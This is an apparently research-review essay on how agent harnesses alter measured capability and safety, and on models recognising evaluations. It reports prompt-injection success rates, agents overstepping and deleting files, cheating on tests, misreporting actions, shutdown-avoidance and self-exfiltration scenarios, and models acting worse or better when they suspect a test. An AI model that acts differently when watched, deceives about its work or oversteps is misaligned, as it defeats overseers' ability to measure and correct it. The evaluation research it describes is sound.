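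The benefit of a more elaborate harness also depends on the kind of task and the strength of the model. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, ran ten open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. For repairing reported problems, the more elaborate harness mainly helped weaker models. On the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, for instance, the advantage of the OpenHands harness over mini-SWE-agent shrinks from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with a stronger model. For open-ended work, such as writing a whole program, only the stronger models benefited from the more elaborate harness. When Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time on open-ended tasks, structured file tools and task-specific helper agents gave the most reliable gains, while compressing the conversation sometimes hurt performance. The full set of parts raised two strong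 models' scores by 7.4 and 6.2 points.

Small differences between harnesses can grow over long jobs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of successive requests on the same codebase and compared three harnesses with mini-SWE-agent, using four models. None of the three completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent. The shortfall ranged from zero, for GPT-5.6 in OpenHands, to 29 points, for GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GLM-5.3-Flash did clearly worse in all three than in mini-SWE-agent, and it also introduced more regressions (faults in code that used to work). Small differences in accuracy on each request might produce such gaps. If one harness gets 95% of requests right and another 92%, their chances of completing ten in a row are 60% and 43%.

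A model's training can also make it depend on one harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained further on records from a single harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the original models' scores varied far less.

Small studies are weak evidence for either side of this disagreement. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, so a small study that finds no difference does little to show that none exists. A large effect found in a small study with single runs may be due to chance. A comparison on 445 tasks can detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

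The larger experiments on code repair still find little difference between harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, a minimal open-source harness, on 642 tasks with two models, and all six differences were under 2 points. Small samples alone therefore don't explain the small effects in this area. For a capable model that repairs code with plenty of context and a working adapter, the score in one harness is a fair guide to the score in another, give or take about 5 points. The evidence doesn't support applying that margin to long chains of requests, open-ended projects or weak models.

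Deployed harnesses also change constantly, but the changes may not affect task success much. Liu and Han note that popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day. In one study they cite, 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant improvement on a fixed model and nearly doubled its token use. In their own test, a year-old release of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 came within one task of the current release on the 45 hardest tasks.

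### The same average from different successes

The browser and terminal agents on ServiceNow had similar scores but solved partly different tasks, and the same can happen when only the harness changes. The clearest example is *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents office tasks with consequences, such as refunding a duplicate charge. An agent succeeds only if it checks the required facts before taking exactly the right action, so one that refunds the correct charge without confirming that it was a duplicate fails. Lin and colleagues ran five models on the same 570 cases, three times each, both in a harness associated with the model's family and in Inspect, with the same tools in both.

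| Model | Own harness | Inspect | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.6% | 58.4% | +4.2 (−0.7 to +9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7% | 56.0% | +4.7 (0.0 to +9.5) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.9% | 53.5% | +4.4 (+1.1 to +7.9) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 62.1% | 59.3% | +2.8 (−1.2 to +6.8) |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.6% | 35.4% | −6.8 (−11.2 to −2.5) |

An evaluator using Inspect would have predicted scores 3 to 5 points too low for four models and 7 points too high for GLM-5.2. The predicted ranking would have been nearly right, since only Claude and Qwen change places and they are within about a point of each other in both columns.

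The individual cases look less reassuring. Lin and colleagues counted a case as solved in a harness if at least two of the three runs succeeded. By that rule, Qwen's two harnesses disagreed on 134 of the 570 cases, or nearly a quarter. It solved 75 only in Qwen Code and 59 only in Inspect, and these mostly cancelled out. The arithmetic is simple:

```
difference in score   = (only A − only B) / all cases = (75 − 59) / 570 =  2.8%
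share of disagreement = (only A + only B) / all cases = (75 + 59) / 570 = 23.5%
```

The difference in score contains no information about the disagreement. Two harnesses that each solve 60 of 100 tasks might solve the same 60, or might have only 20 in common. Adding two of the comparisons from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* shows how loosely the two quantities are connected:

| Comparison | Cases | Solved only in the first | Solved only in the second | Disagreement | Difference in points |
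|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code and Inspect | 570 | 75 | 59 | 23.5% | +2.8 |
| GLM-5.3, mini-SWE-agent and Pi | 642 | 15 | 21 | 5.6% | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3, Pi and OpenCode | 642 | 6 | 17 | 3.6% | −1.7 |

The Kimi comparison has the least disagreement of the three, but it is the only one with a statistically significant difference in score, because most of its disagreements are in the same direction. A split at least as uneven as Qwen's 75 to 59 would arise by chance about one time in five.

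Some of the 134 disagreements are also due to chance, because an agent's result on the same task can change between runs. Liu and Han tested whether each harness has tasks that it reliably wins. Using the two Qwen models, they took the hard tasks on which two harnesses had disagreed in both of two runs. The same harness won both times on five tasks and the winner switched on seven, which is about what chance would produce. When they compared two models in the same harness, the same model won both times on 10 of 15 tasks. So a model seems to have tasks that it reliably wins, but there is little sign that a harness does.

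Weaker coding models show even less overlap. In *Pairing Matters* (2026), Qwen3-Coder solved 79 tasks in at least one of six harnesses but only five in all six. Six runs in a single harness would also have left a gap between the number of tasks solved at least once and the number solved every time, though probably a smaller one.

This matters less to a company that gives an agent thousands of similar jobs, because the company cares about the average, which carries over fairly well. A hospital that wants to know whether an agent can complete one particular procedure shouldn't rely on a single success in a test harness. It needs repeated runs of that procedure in the deployed harness, since results there may also differ from one run to the next.

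A model can fail equally often in two harnesses but in different ways. On tasks that required one action, GLM-5.2 failed about two thirds of the time in both harnesses. In ZCode, its family's harness, it acted before it had the evidence in 66% of cases and failed to act in 1%. In Inspect, those figures were 29% and 37%. With refunds, acting too early can mean paying people who aren't owed money, while failing to act can leave customers unpaid.

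### Resistance to attack

The largest harness effects appear when somebody plants hostile instructions in material that the agent reads. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, built 128 cases in which an agent does an ordinary job for its owner and meets such an instruction along the way, for example in a configuration file, a message or a stored note. They ran four models in three open-source harnesses, three times per case. These are the attack success rates:

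| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

The attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2 more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot, although it completed its ordinary job in 95% of runs in OpenClaw and 93% in Nanobot. Results for the same model and harness typically varied by 2 to 4 percentage points between repetitions, so chance can't explain the 42-point gap between the two harnesses. MiniMax M3 was the safest model in OpenClaw and Hermes, but GLM-5.2 was the safest in Nanobot. Kimi K2.6 was the most vulnerable, or tied for most vulnerable, in all three harnesses, so a buyer who only wanted to avoid the most vulnerable model could have tested in any of them.

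GPT-5.4 graded these runs, and its grades for attack success matched fixed checks in about 90% of a sample. The remaining disagreement matters for small gaps between models but not for large ones.

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless twin that needs the same skills. An agent's safety score covers only tasks whose twin it completed in all four attempts, so that it can't look safe just because it got stuck before reaching the danger. Programs, rather than a judge model, determine whether the harm happened, for instance by checking whether a dummy password reached a server. The experiment covered 11 models and five harnesses in 51 combinations.

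GLM-5.3 is the most extreme case. It passed 96.2% of the twins in both mini-SWE-agent and Codex, but attacks succeeded on 28.4% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in Codex. The scoring widens that gap in percentage points, because an attack counts as successful if any of four runs is harmful. If every task carried the same risk, about 8% of single runs in mini-SWE-agent and 31% in Codex would be harmful, still almost a fourfold difference.

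Feng and colleagues suspect Codex's instructions, which tell the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request. mini-SWE-agent has no such instruction. In one Codex run, Kimi K3 recognised that a requested change would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but decided that the harness left no room to ask and went ahead. In another run with the same harness, it decided that the instruction to keep going did not justify bypassing its safety judgement, and it stopped.

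This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Kimi K3's attack success rate was only 4 points higher in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, and Qwen3.8-27B's rose by about the same amount. GLM-5.3 was also much more vulnerable in Pi (45.5%) than in mini-SWE-agent, even though Pi has no instruction to persist. Something about how GLM-5.3 interacts with these harnesses matters, but nobody has isolated it.

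Adding a harness to a model can also change how it responds to openly harmful requests. This matters because developers' published safety scores often come from direct calls to the model. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, gave four GPT models 50 harmful chemistry requests, with and without each of five harnesses for scientific work. They counted an attack as successful if any of three answers to the request was harmful.

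With direct requests, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 2% to 72% in a harness called DrugAgent and to 20% and 24% in two others, but didn't change in a fourth. No harness raised the rate for GPT-6-Luna. An automated attack that reworded refused requests affected GPT-5.5 more uniformly, succeeding 2% of the time against the bare model and 38% to 60% of the time with a harness. But one harness reduced the same attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 by 20 points. Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of the harnesses caused these changes. Their experiment shows that a bare model's refusal rate is weak evidence about an agent built on it. Going from a bare model to an agent is a bigger change than going from a test harness to a deployed one.

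### Misconduct without an attacker

Most deployed agents aren't under attack most of the time, so it matters whether the harness also affects ordinary misbehaviour. Here the studies disagree.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do more than the user asked. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only backup of a set of passwords. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Across 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one harness and 27.7% in another. Every model had its lowest rate in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask whether to continue. Rates were between 5.4% and 27.7% in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which ran with their permission checks off.

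An agent that stops to ask takes fewer actions of every kind, including harmful ones. In deployment, the user might read the list of files and say no, or might press "yes" without reading it. The OpenHands figure therefore depends on the user's answer, which the test leaves out, and the figures for the other three depend on a permission setting that many users keep switched on.

Wording also affects behaviour. When Qu and colleagues removed the paragraph of the request that stated what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code's rate on matched scenarios rose from zero to 17.1%. A company could put a similar paragraph in its system prompt, and its agent might then behave much better than a tested agent with the same model and tools.

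*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found no clear effect of the harness on cheating. Its agents built statistical models from data containing an optional shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. Cheating was 4.7 points higher when GPT-5.4 ran in OpenCode instead of its usual harness, Codex, and 4.2 points lower when Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in OpenCode instead of Claude Code. Both intervals include zero. With only about 100 matched runs per model, the comparison could easily have missed a difference of 10 points, but it is evidence against differences near the size of those that Qu and colleagues found.

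The difference between these studies makes sense. Asking for permission gives an agent a chance to avoid deleting the wrong file, and a harness can encourage or discourage asking. The shortcut in the cheating tasks was in the data, which every harness delivered unchanged, and no harness had a feature aimed at the shortcut.

### Whether conduct depends more on the harness

Comparing a 2-point effect on code repair with a 42-point effect on attacks is unfair, because the studies used different models, harnesses and tasks. *HarnessRisk* and *V³AST-Bench* allow a better comparison, since both measured attack success and ordinary competence for the same combinations. For each model, one can take the gap between its highest and lowest result across harnesses:

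| | Models | Median gap in attack success | Median gap in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessRisk | 4 | about 27 points | about 9 points |
| V³AST-Bench | 11 | about 9 points | about 4 points |

Attack success varied more in both. The fourfold differences are real, but they are also the cases that get the most attention. GLM-5.3 was an outlier in *V³AST-Bench*, with a gap of 49 points when the next largest was under 15. For Claude Opus 4.8, competence varied more than safety, by 12 points compared with 8.

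One reason to expect the general pattern is that an agent can recover from a mistake in an ordinary task but can't undo leaking a password. In an ordinary task, it can read the error message and try again, so different harnesses often lead to the same working result. An attacker needs only one bad step, and a small change in how the harness presents a suspicious message may be enough to cause it.

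Part of the contrast, however, comes from how the results were measured. Most agents completed over 90% of the ordinary tasks, which left little room for improvement. Raising the completion rate from 92% to 96% halves the failures but is a gain of only 4 percentage points, while halving an attack success rate of 40% is a drop of 20.

The harnesses in these tests also had different tools, so a difference in results between two harnesses may come from a missing command or from how a tool labels the source of a message. Lin and colleagues kept the tools the same and found gaps of no more than 7 points on tasks that partly measure care. This suggests the tools may account for some of the larger gaps in other tests, but their tasks contained no attacker, so the comparison can't confirm it.

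When inputs are hostile, the results also depend on the attack. An instruction hidden in a configuration file tests how a harness handles configuration files, and a different set of attacks could favour a different harness. Feng and colleagues tuned their tasks with one small model in mini-SWE-agent, keeping mostly those on which the model did harm. They also ran Claude Code and Codex without permission checks or Codex's built-in sandbox, so the rates they measured don't apply to users who leave those protections on.

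A change in question format can look like an effect of the harness. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested three ways of organising a model's work on standard safety questions. Two had little effect, including a multi-agent arrangement that moved the pooled result by 0.8 points. The third, which splits the work into parts and recombines the answers, seemed to have a larger effect, but a further experiment suggested that it had changed the format of the questions. Switching the same questions from multiple choice to free answers alone moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 points.

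Separating these causes would take experiments that change one part of a harness at a time. A simple one would be to delete the instruction to persist from Codex's system prompt and rerun GLM-5.3 on the same tasks with everything else unchanged.

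## Whether the model can tell the test from deployment

An evaluation can match the tools, environment and harness of deployment and still give a misleading result, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. It distorts a result only if the model suspects a test more often in tests than in deployment and the suspicion changes what it does.

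A hypothetical agent misbehaves in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 6% when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 50% of its test runs and 10% of its deployment runs.

```
Test:        0.50 × 2%  +  0.50 × 6%   =  4.0%
Deployment:  0.10 × 2%  +  0.90 × 6%   =  5.6%
Difference:  (0.50 − 0.10) × (6% − 2%) =  1.6 points
```

Suspicion of being tested would cause no difference between an agent's behaviour in tests and in deployment if the agent were equally suspicious in both, however strongly suspicion affected it. The same would be true if the agent recognised every test and behaved the same anyway. Most of the research so far concerns how often models recognise tests, which is easier to measure than how recognition affects their behaviour.

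### Clues in the environment and clues in the task

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes two ways a model can recognise a test. The first is through the environment, as when an agent lists a project's files and finds three tidy scripts with no version history, or searches for a line of code and then finds it missing from the file. The second is through the task. An agent that finds a notice saying a new model will replace it tonight, next to an unlocked script that would stop the replacement, has good reason to suspect a test even on a real computer.

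Real shell and browser tools reduce only the clues to testing that come from the environment. Clues in the task are harder to remove because the test often depends on them. For example, a test of whether an agent resists temptation has to include a temptation.

Souly and colleagues argue that clues in the task weaken a test less than they seem to. If the same task turned up in deployment, the model would be suspicious there too, so the test would still represent deployment. In the calculation above, the two suspicion rates would rise together. This is a good argument when the real situation looks as contrived as the test. But in a real case of falsified safety records, the incriminating email would probably be buried in years of dull correspondence, while in an evaluator's version the model may reach it within a few messages.

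Models seem to find some real requests suspicious. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rank pairs of real conversations by realism. It tended to rank conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. Yet when Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 answered such requests, they mentioned a possible test only about 1% of the time. Models therefore express much more suspicion when asked to look for a test than they do unprompted.

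Whether a model recognises a test may also depend more on the task than on its surroundings. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, for open-weight models in scenarios designed to tempt them into misconduct, awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was.

### Three measures of recognition

The simplest measure is *stated suspicion*, the share of runs in which the model mentions that it may be in a test. A judge model usually finds these remarks by reading the transcript. The measure catches unprompted suspicion, but it is a lower bound because a model can suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic looked in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity for signs that it recognised tests, and concluded that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main behavioural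 tests. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, a LessWrong page that quotes the company's published assessments, adds that the model usually didn't say so.

How much stated suspicion evaluators find also depends on what they can read and which attempts they count. Souly and colleagues found none in GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning. In Petri, the auditor can go back and try again when the target voices suspicion, so a count based on the final attempt can miss suspicion voiced in earlier ones.

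Scores also depend on the choice of judge. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared judges' scores with a person's ratings of 65 transcripts. The rank correlation was 0.82 for Claude Opus 5 when it scored only this trait, and 0.16 for GPT-5.4 when it scored 40 traits at once.

A second measure is *direct questioning*. The evaluator shows a model a finished transcript and asks whether it came from a test. This measures whether the model can recognise tests, though the model may never have considered whether it was being tested during the run.

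*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) scores a model by the probability that it gives a random test transcript a higher suspicion score than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper found two ways this measure can mislead. First, a set of questions that earlier researchers had chosen for one model lowered other models' scores by up to 0.08. Second, which model produced a real transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in suspicion scores, and every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most natural. If a study compares one model's test transcripts with another model's real ones, a difference in style can therefore look like a difference in realism.

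Judges can also be overconfident. Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate single transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), and it sometimes confidently classified real coding sessions as tests.

They preferred a third measure, the *realism win rate*. A judge model receives one test transcript and one real transcript and must choose the more realistic. The evaluator repeats this with the same test transcript and other real ones. If the judge wrongly chooses the test transcript in 8 of 25 pairs, the result is

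```
realism win rate = 8 / 25 = 32%
```

The judge is right in the other 68% of pairs. A test would score about 50% if the judge could never tell it from deployment, and zero if the judge always spotted it. Because the judge must choose between the two, a general tendency to suspect that everything is a test has less effect than it does with direct questioning.

The score for a single transcript is imprecise. If the 25 comparisons were independent, 8 errors would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 17% to 52%, so studies average over many transcripts. The choice of real transcripts is a bigger problem. If the test involves sabotage and the real sessions involve fixing buttons, the judge can identify the test by its more dramatic subject without noticing anything false in the environment.

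Even real transcripts may not score 50%. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, real coding sessions scored 43% when Lim and Neo (2026) compared them with a fixed set of 30 other real sessions. Tests that continued a real session from partway through scored 42%, and tests that an auditor built from scratch scored 29%. The 42% is close to the best possible result with those comparison transcripts, though starting with text from a real session helped these tests.

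The judge can also compare a finished transcript with a real one, which the tested model cannot do. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat the judge's ability as closer to an upper bound on recognition and the tested model's stated suspicion as a lower bound. The gap between the two can be wide.

### Copying Claude Code

Souly and colleagues wanted to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research, so they needed scenarios that the models wouldn't recognise as tests. They started with Petri, but its auditor often invented suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. To make the scenarios more realistic, they intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers, then imitated Claude Code's system prompt, tools and the way it manages context. Sonnet 4.5 played the user and wrote the tool results.

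To isolate the effect of the environment, the researchers took records of their colleagues' ordinary work with Claude Code, had a model summarise each task, and ran the summaries through the imitation. They then showed models one real transcript and one re-created one, and asked which came from a test. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most of the others did worse than chance.

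That is an impressive result for an environment in which no command ever ran, but 62% probably makes the environment look more realistic than it is. Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real transcripts, while each judge read its own test transcripts, so a difference in writing style may have hidden faults in the environment. A model that scores well below 50% has also noticed some difference between the two sets, but has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

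The imitation removed much of what made the environment look like a test, but the tasks still looked like tests. Every model that judged the sabotage scenarios could still recognise them, and the models' explanations often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject. Across the institute's research scenarios, with reasoning on, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%.

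### Real prompts, tool definitions and code

Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. In each of their five main scenarios, the user asks an agent to fix a bug without touching the tests, but one test is impossible to pass. The agent can cheat by rewriting that test. Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge.

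The realism win rate, averaged over 50 runs, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Out of every 25 pairs, the judge went from about one mistake to about eight, so it still identified the test about two-thirds of the time.

In its explanations, the judge complained much less often that a transcript was "too clean" when the auditor had the library, and less often about unrealistic users and artificial pressure. But it complained slightly more often that tool results contradicted each other. Kissane and colleagues think this is probably because a real codebase is more complicated, which makes it harder for the auditor to keep track of what each command should return. The auditor still wrote those results itself, even when it had real files to draw on.

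The library did little for a scenario in which the agent could prevent its own shutdown. The win rate against a more varied set of real conversations stayed near zero. Making the scenario more detailed and plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library raised it only to 19.3%.

### Running the real harness

In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues went further with DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), which runs the target model inside a real harness (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI) and intercepts the traffic between the two. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the model gets the product's own system prompt and tool definitions, but the auditor simulates the results of its tool calls. Only planning and bookkeeping tools actually run. The auditor can also rewrite the notes that the harness adds about the user's machine.

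In none of the three studies, then, did an ordinary shell command return its real output to the model:

| | Souly and colleagues | Kissane and colleagues | Ahlqvist and colleagues (DISH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness program | Imitated | Imitated | Real |
| System prompt | Imitated | Real text, which the auditor could adapt | Real |
| Tool definitions | Imitated | Real text, which the auditor could adapt | Real |
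| Codebase | Invented | Real files for the auditor to use | Invented |
| Tool results | Written by a model | Written by a model | Written by a model, except for planning and bookkeeping |
| User | Played by a model | Played by a model | Played by a model |

On 24 coding scenarios, with each target model judging its own transcripts, DISH had these effects on the realism win rate:

| Target and judge | Petri alone | With DISH |
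|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% |

Only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant, and stated suspicion stayed about the same. Most of these scenarios offered the agent something dramatic, such as a chance to copy itself out of the company's control, and using a real harness does not make such an event any more typical of ordinary work.

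The same study introduced *critique refinement*, which improves what the auditor writes. Before each turn, the auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result. A copy of the target model criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like deployment, and the auditor revises it. After two rounds, the copy picks the most convincing version. Over about 150 varied scenarios, Sonnet 4.6's win rate rose from 10% to 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 14% to 23%. The win rates for Opus 4.8 (2% to 7%) and GPT-5.5 (1% to 6%) rose less, and both models remained hard to fool. Stated suspicion also fell.

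A drawback of critique refinement is that the most natural next message often doesn't test anything. With GPT-5.5, the score for how faithfully the auditor carried out the intended test fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The gains in realism persisted in the scenarios where the auditor kept to the intended test.

Judges' preferences are more useful for comparing methods than for measuring how realistic a test is. When Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created ordinary tasks for Opus 4.7, judges preferred the DISH version to the plain Petri version in 59% of direct comparisons. But when each was compared with the original sessions, judges preferred the DISH version 13.6% of the time and the Petri version 15.8%. Two transcripts can look false in different ways, and which one seems more realistic may depend on what the judge compares it with.

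### Why ordinary tasks became recognisable again

Ahlqvist and colleagues repeated the institute's exercise with newer models and found that simulating ordinary coding work was still difficult. They took the opening message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the auditor re-create the rest, and compared each re-creation with the original. With the better of the two methods, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 mistook the re-creation for the real session less than 20% of the time. The institute's best judge, at 62% accuracy, had made the same mistake 38% of the time, which had suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

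Part of this drop comes from the change of measure. When both transcripts start from the same request, the judge can concentrate on differences in the environment. Ahlqvist and colleagues also compared every re-creation with all 50 real sessions, which is closer to the institute's comparison of two collections. The win rates were higher:

| Target and judge | Petri alone | DISH | Critique refinement |
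|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.9% | 44.4% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.8% | 22.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.1% | 29.0% | 27.1% |

On this looser comparison, Opus 4.8 identified the improved tests about 72% of the time, so its lead over the institute's best model is 10 points rather than more than 18. The two studies also used different real sessions and different imitations, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

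The comparison within the table is more reliable. With Petri alone, Haiku 4.5 was close to guessing and Opus 4.8 was right 86% of the time. Haiku is smaller as well as older, so this column doesn't isolate the effect of age. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues provide better evidence of that effect. They tested 12 models on transcripts from benchmarks and real use, and in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) the newest model was the best at telling the two apart.

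The likely reason is that a stronger model can check more of the invented world. Over a long session, the file sizes, dates, version identifiers and test results all have to be consistent, and a judge needs to find only one inconsistency. In one of Lim and Neo's tests, Kimi K3 wrote that an invented version identifier looked like a "fake mocked value".

If invented output is the main clue left, real tools should make tests harder to recognise, and some evidence from inside the models supports this. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used *probes*, which estimate from a model's internal activity whether it represents the situation as a test. In the result quoted on the LessWrong page, standard audits scored much higher than audits backed by a working sandbox, which scored modestly higher than real use inside the company. Three probes gave this same order, though such probes are imperfect, and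 Anthropic called one it used on Mythos Preview "somewhat noisy". This result supports the usual argument for real tools better than any of the three realism studies does, because it compares tests with and without real tools.

Even when the sandbox works, a strange task can still reveal to the model that it is being tested. OpenAI also found substantially more awareness of being tested in traditional evaluations than in production traffic (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026).

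### What happens to conduct when tests become more realistic

If recognising a test strongly affected how a model behaves, more realistic tests should change its behaviour. Kissane and colleagues measured cheating and found no significant change in Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the realism win rate had risen sevenfold. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic tests, but the margin of error was large.

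This is mildly reassuring about tests of cheating on code, but it is weak evidence about test recognition in general, because the judge could still identify most of the improved tests. A model that behaves well whenever it has some suspicion might have behaved well in both versions. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models may change their behaviour only when they are at least 99% sure whether they are in a test or in deployment.

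Ahlqvist and colleagues did find changes. With critique refinement, a score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. The transcripts show why. In one scenario, the model is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. The plain version makes this explicit and opens with a bare request for drugs, which every model refused. In the realistic version, the system prompt reads like one for ordinary shop software, and the customer asks for sellers with good reviews, citing a bad experience with a scammer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 refused, but Sonnet 4.6 searched the listings, returned a ranked table of sellers and recognised the problem only a turn later.

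GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem. In the plain version of a power station scenario, it was given evidence of falsified emissions reports and an order to stand down, with a false filing due within the hour. It disobeyed the order and alerted the regulator. In the realistic version, there was no such crisis and a manager could be reached, so GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the authorised system and left the decision to management.

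These shifts can't be attributed to recognition alone, because the realistic tests also differed in ways that might have changed the behaviour of a model with no knowledge of evaluations. Harmful requests were less obvious and built up more slowly, there was less pressure to act, and the conversations were longer, which in itself created new chances to misbehave. The number of Opus 4.8 transcripts with serious misreporting, such as claiming to have sent an email without an email tool, rose from 5 to 14.

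Results from Gram, Google DeepMind's Petri-style system for auditing Gemini agents, are ambiguous in the same way. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that measured sabotage fell to near zero once the environments were more realistic and contained fewer nudges to misbehave. This is good reason to doubt that the earlier, higher rates predict behaviour in deployment, but it doesn't show how much of the fall came from realism and how much from having fewer nudges.

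Lim and Neo's results suggest that the scenario usually matters more. Their three scenarios had almost the same effect on realism, yet the share of runs showing the behaviour ranged from 1% to 94% depending on the scenario and model.

### Evidence that tests understate misconduct

To isolate the effect of recognising a test, an experimenter has to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested and keep the task the same. The crudest way is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how much models' own values bias their answers, put a note before each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The bias fell greatly in the task where this was tried, so at least some models behave better when told they are being tested. The result also suggests that these models hadn't already assumed they were being tested,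 because the note would have made little difference if they had.

Anthropic has tried the reverse by *steering*, which means altering a model's internal activity during a run, in this case to suppress the representation of being in a test. The LessWrong page collects the rates of misaligned behaviour in the company's automated audits:

| Model | Normal | With recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|
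| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 17.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.5% | 3.2% |

All three rates rose, and Opus 4.6's more than doubled under the version of the intervention with the largest effect. The other two rose by less than one percentage point, but their starting rates were low, so these were relative increases of 25% to 40%. Opus 4.7's largest increase was in unprompted deception, including made-up data. Anthropic called the results "moderately concerning" because some of the model's apparent honesty might depend on test-like conditions.

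Steering may affect more than the model's belief that it is being tested, and it may not remove that belief. In one very unrealistic test of Opus 4.6, a readout of the model's internal activity still found signs that the model recognised the test in 62% of cases after steering, down from 98%. The true effect of recognition could therefore be larger or smaller than the table shows.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found a similar pattern without intervening. Models controlled a simulated robot, or advised on what a robot should do, in situations with a hidden danger. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation. An obvious danger might make a model both more suspicious and more careful, even if the suspicion itself had no effect.

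### Evidence that tests overstate misconduct

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always act more cautiously. In one of Alt's episodes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised that pouring bleach into acid would release poisonous gas and that it was probably in a simulated evaluation. It reasoned that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done" and poured the bleach into the acid.

In *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda discuss the possibility that Google's Gemini models behave worse when they recognise a test. A model that takes an ethical scenario for a capability puzzle may do whatever seems to solve the puzzle. They conclude that alignment tests often fail to provide even a one-sided bound on misconduct in deployment. If recognition only made models behave better, an evaluator could treat the measured rate of misconduct as a minimum. Since it can also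 make them behave worse, the true rate may be higher or lower than the measured one.

The newer Claude models in Anthropic's rebuilt hacking exercise fit this reading, since they did serious harm only once they had recognised the simulation.

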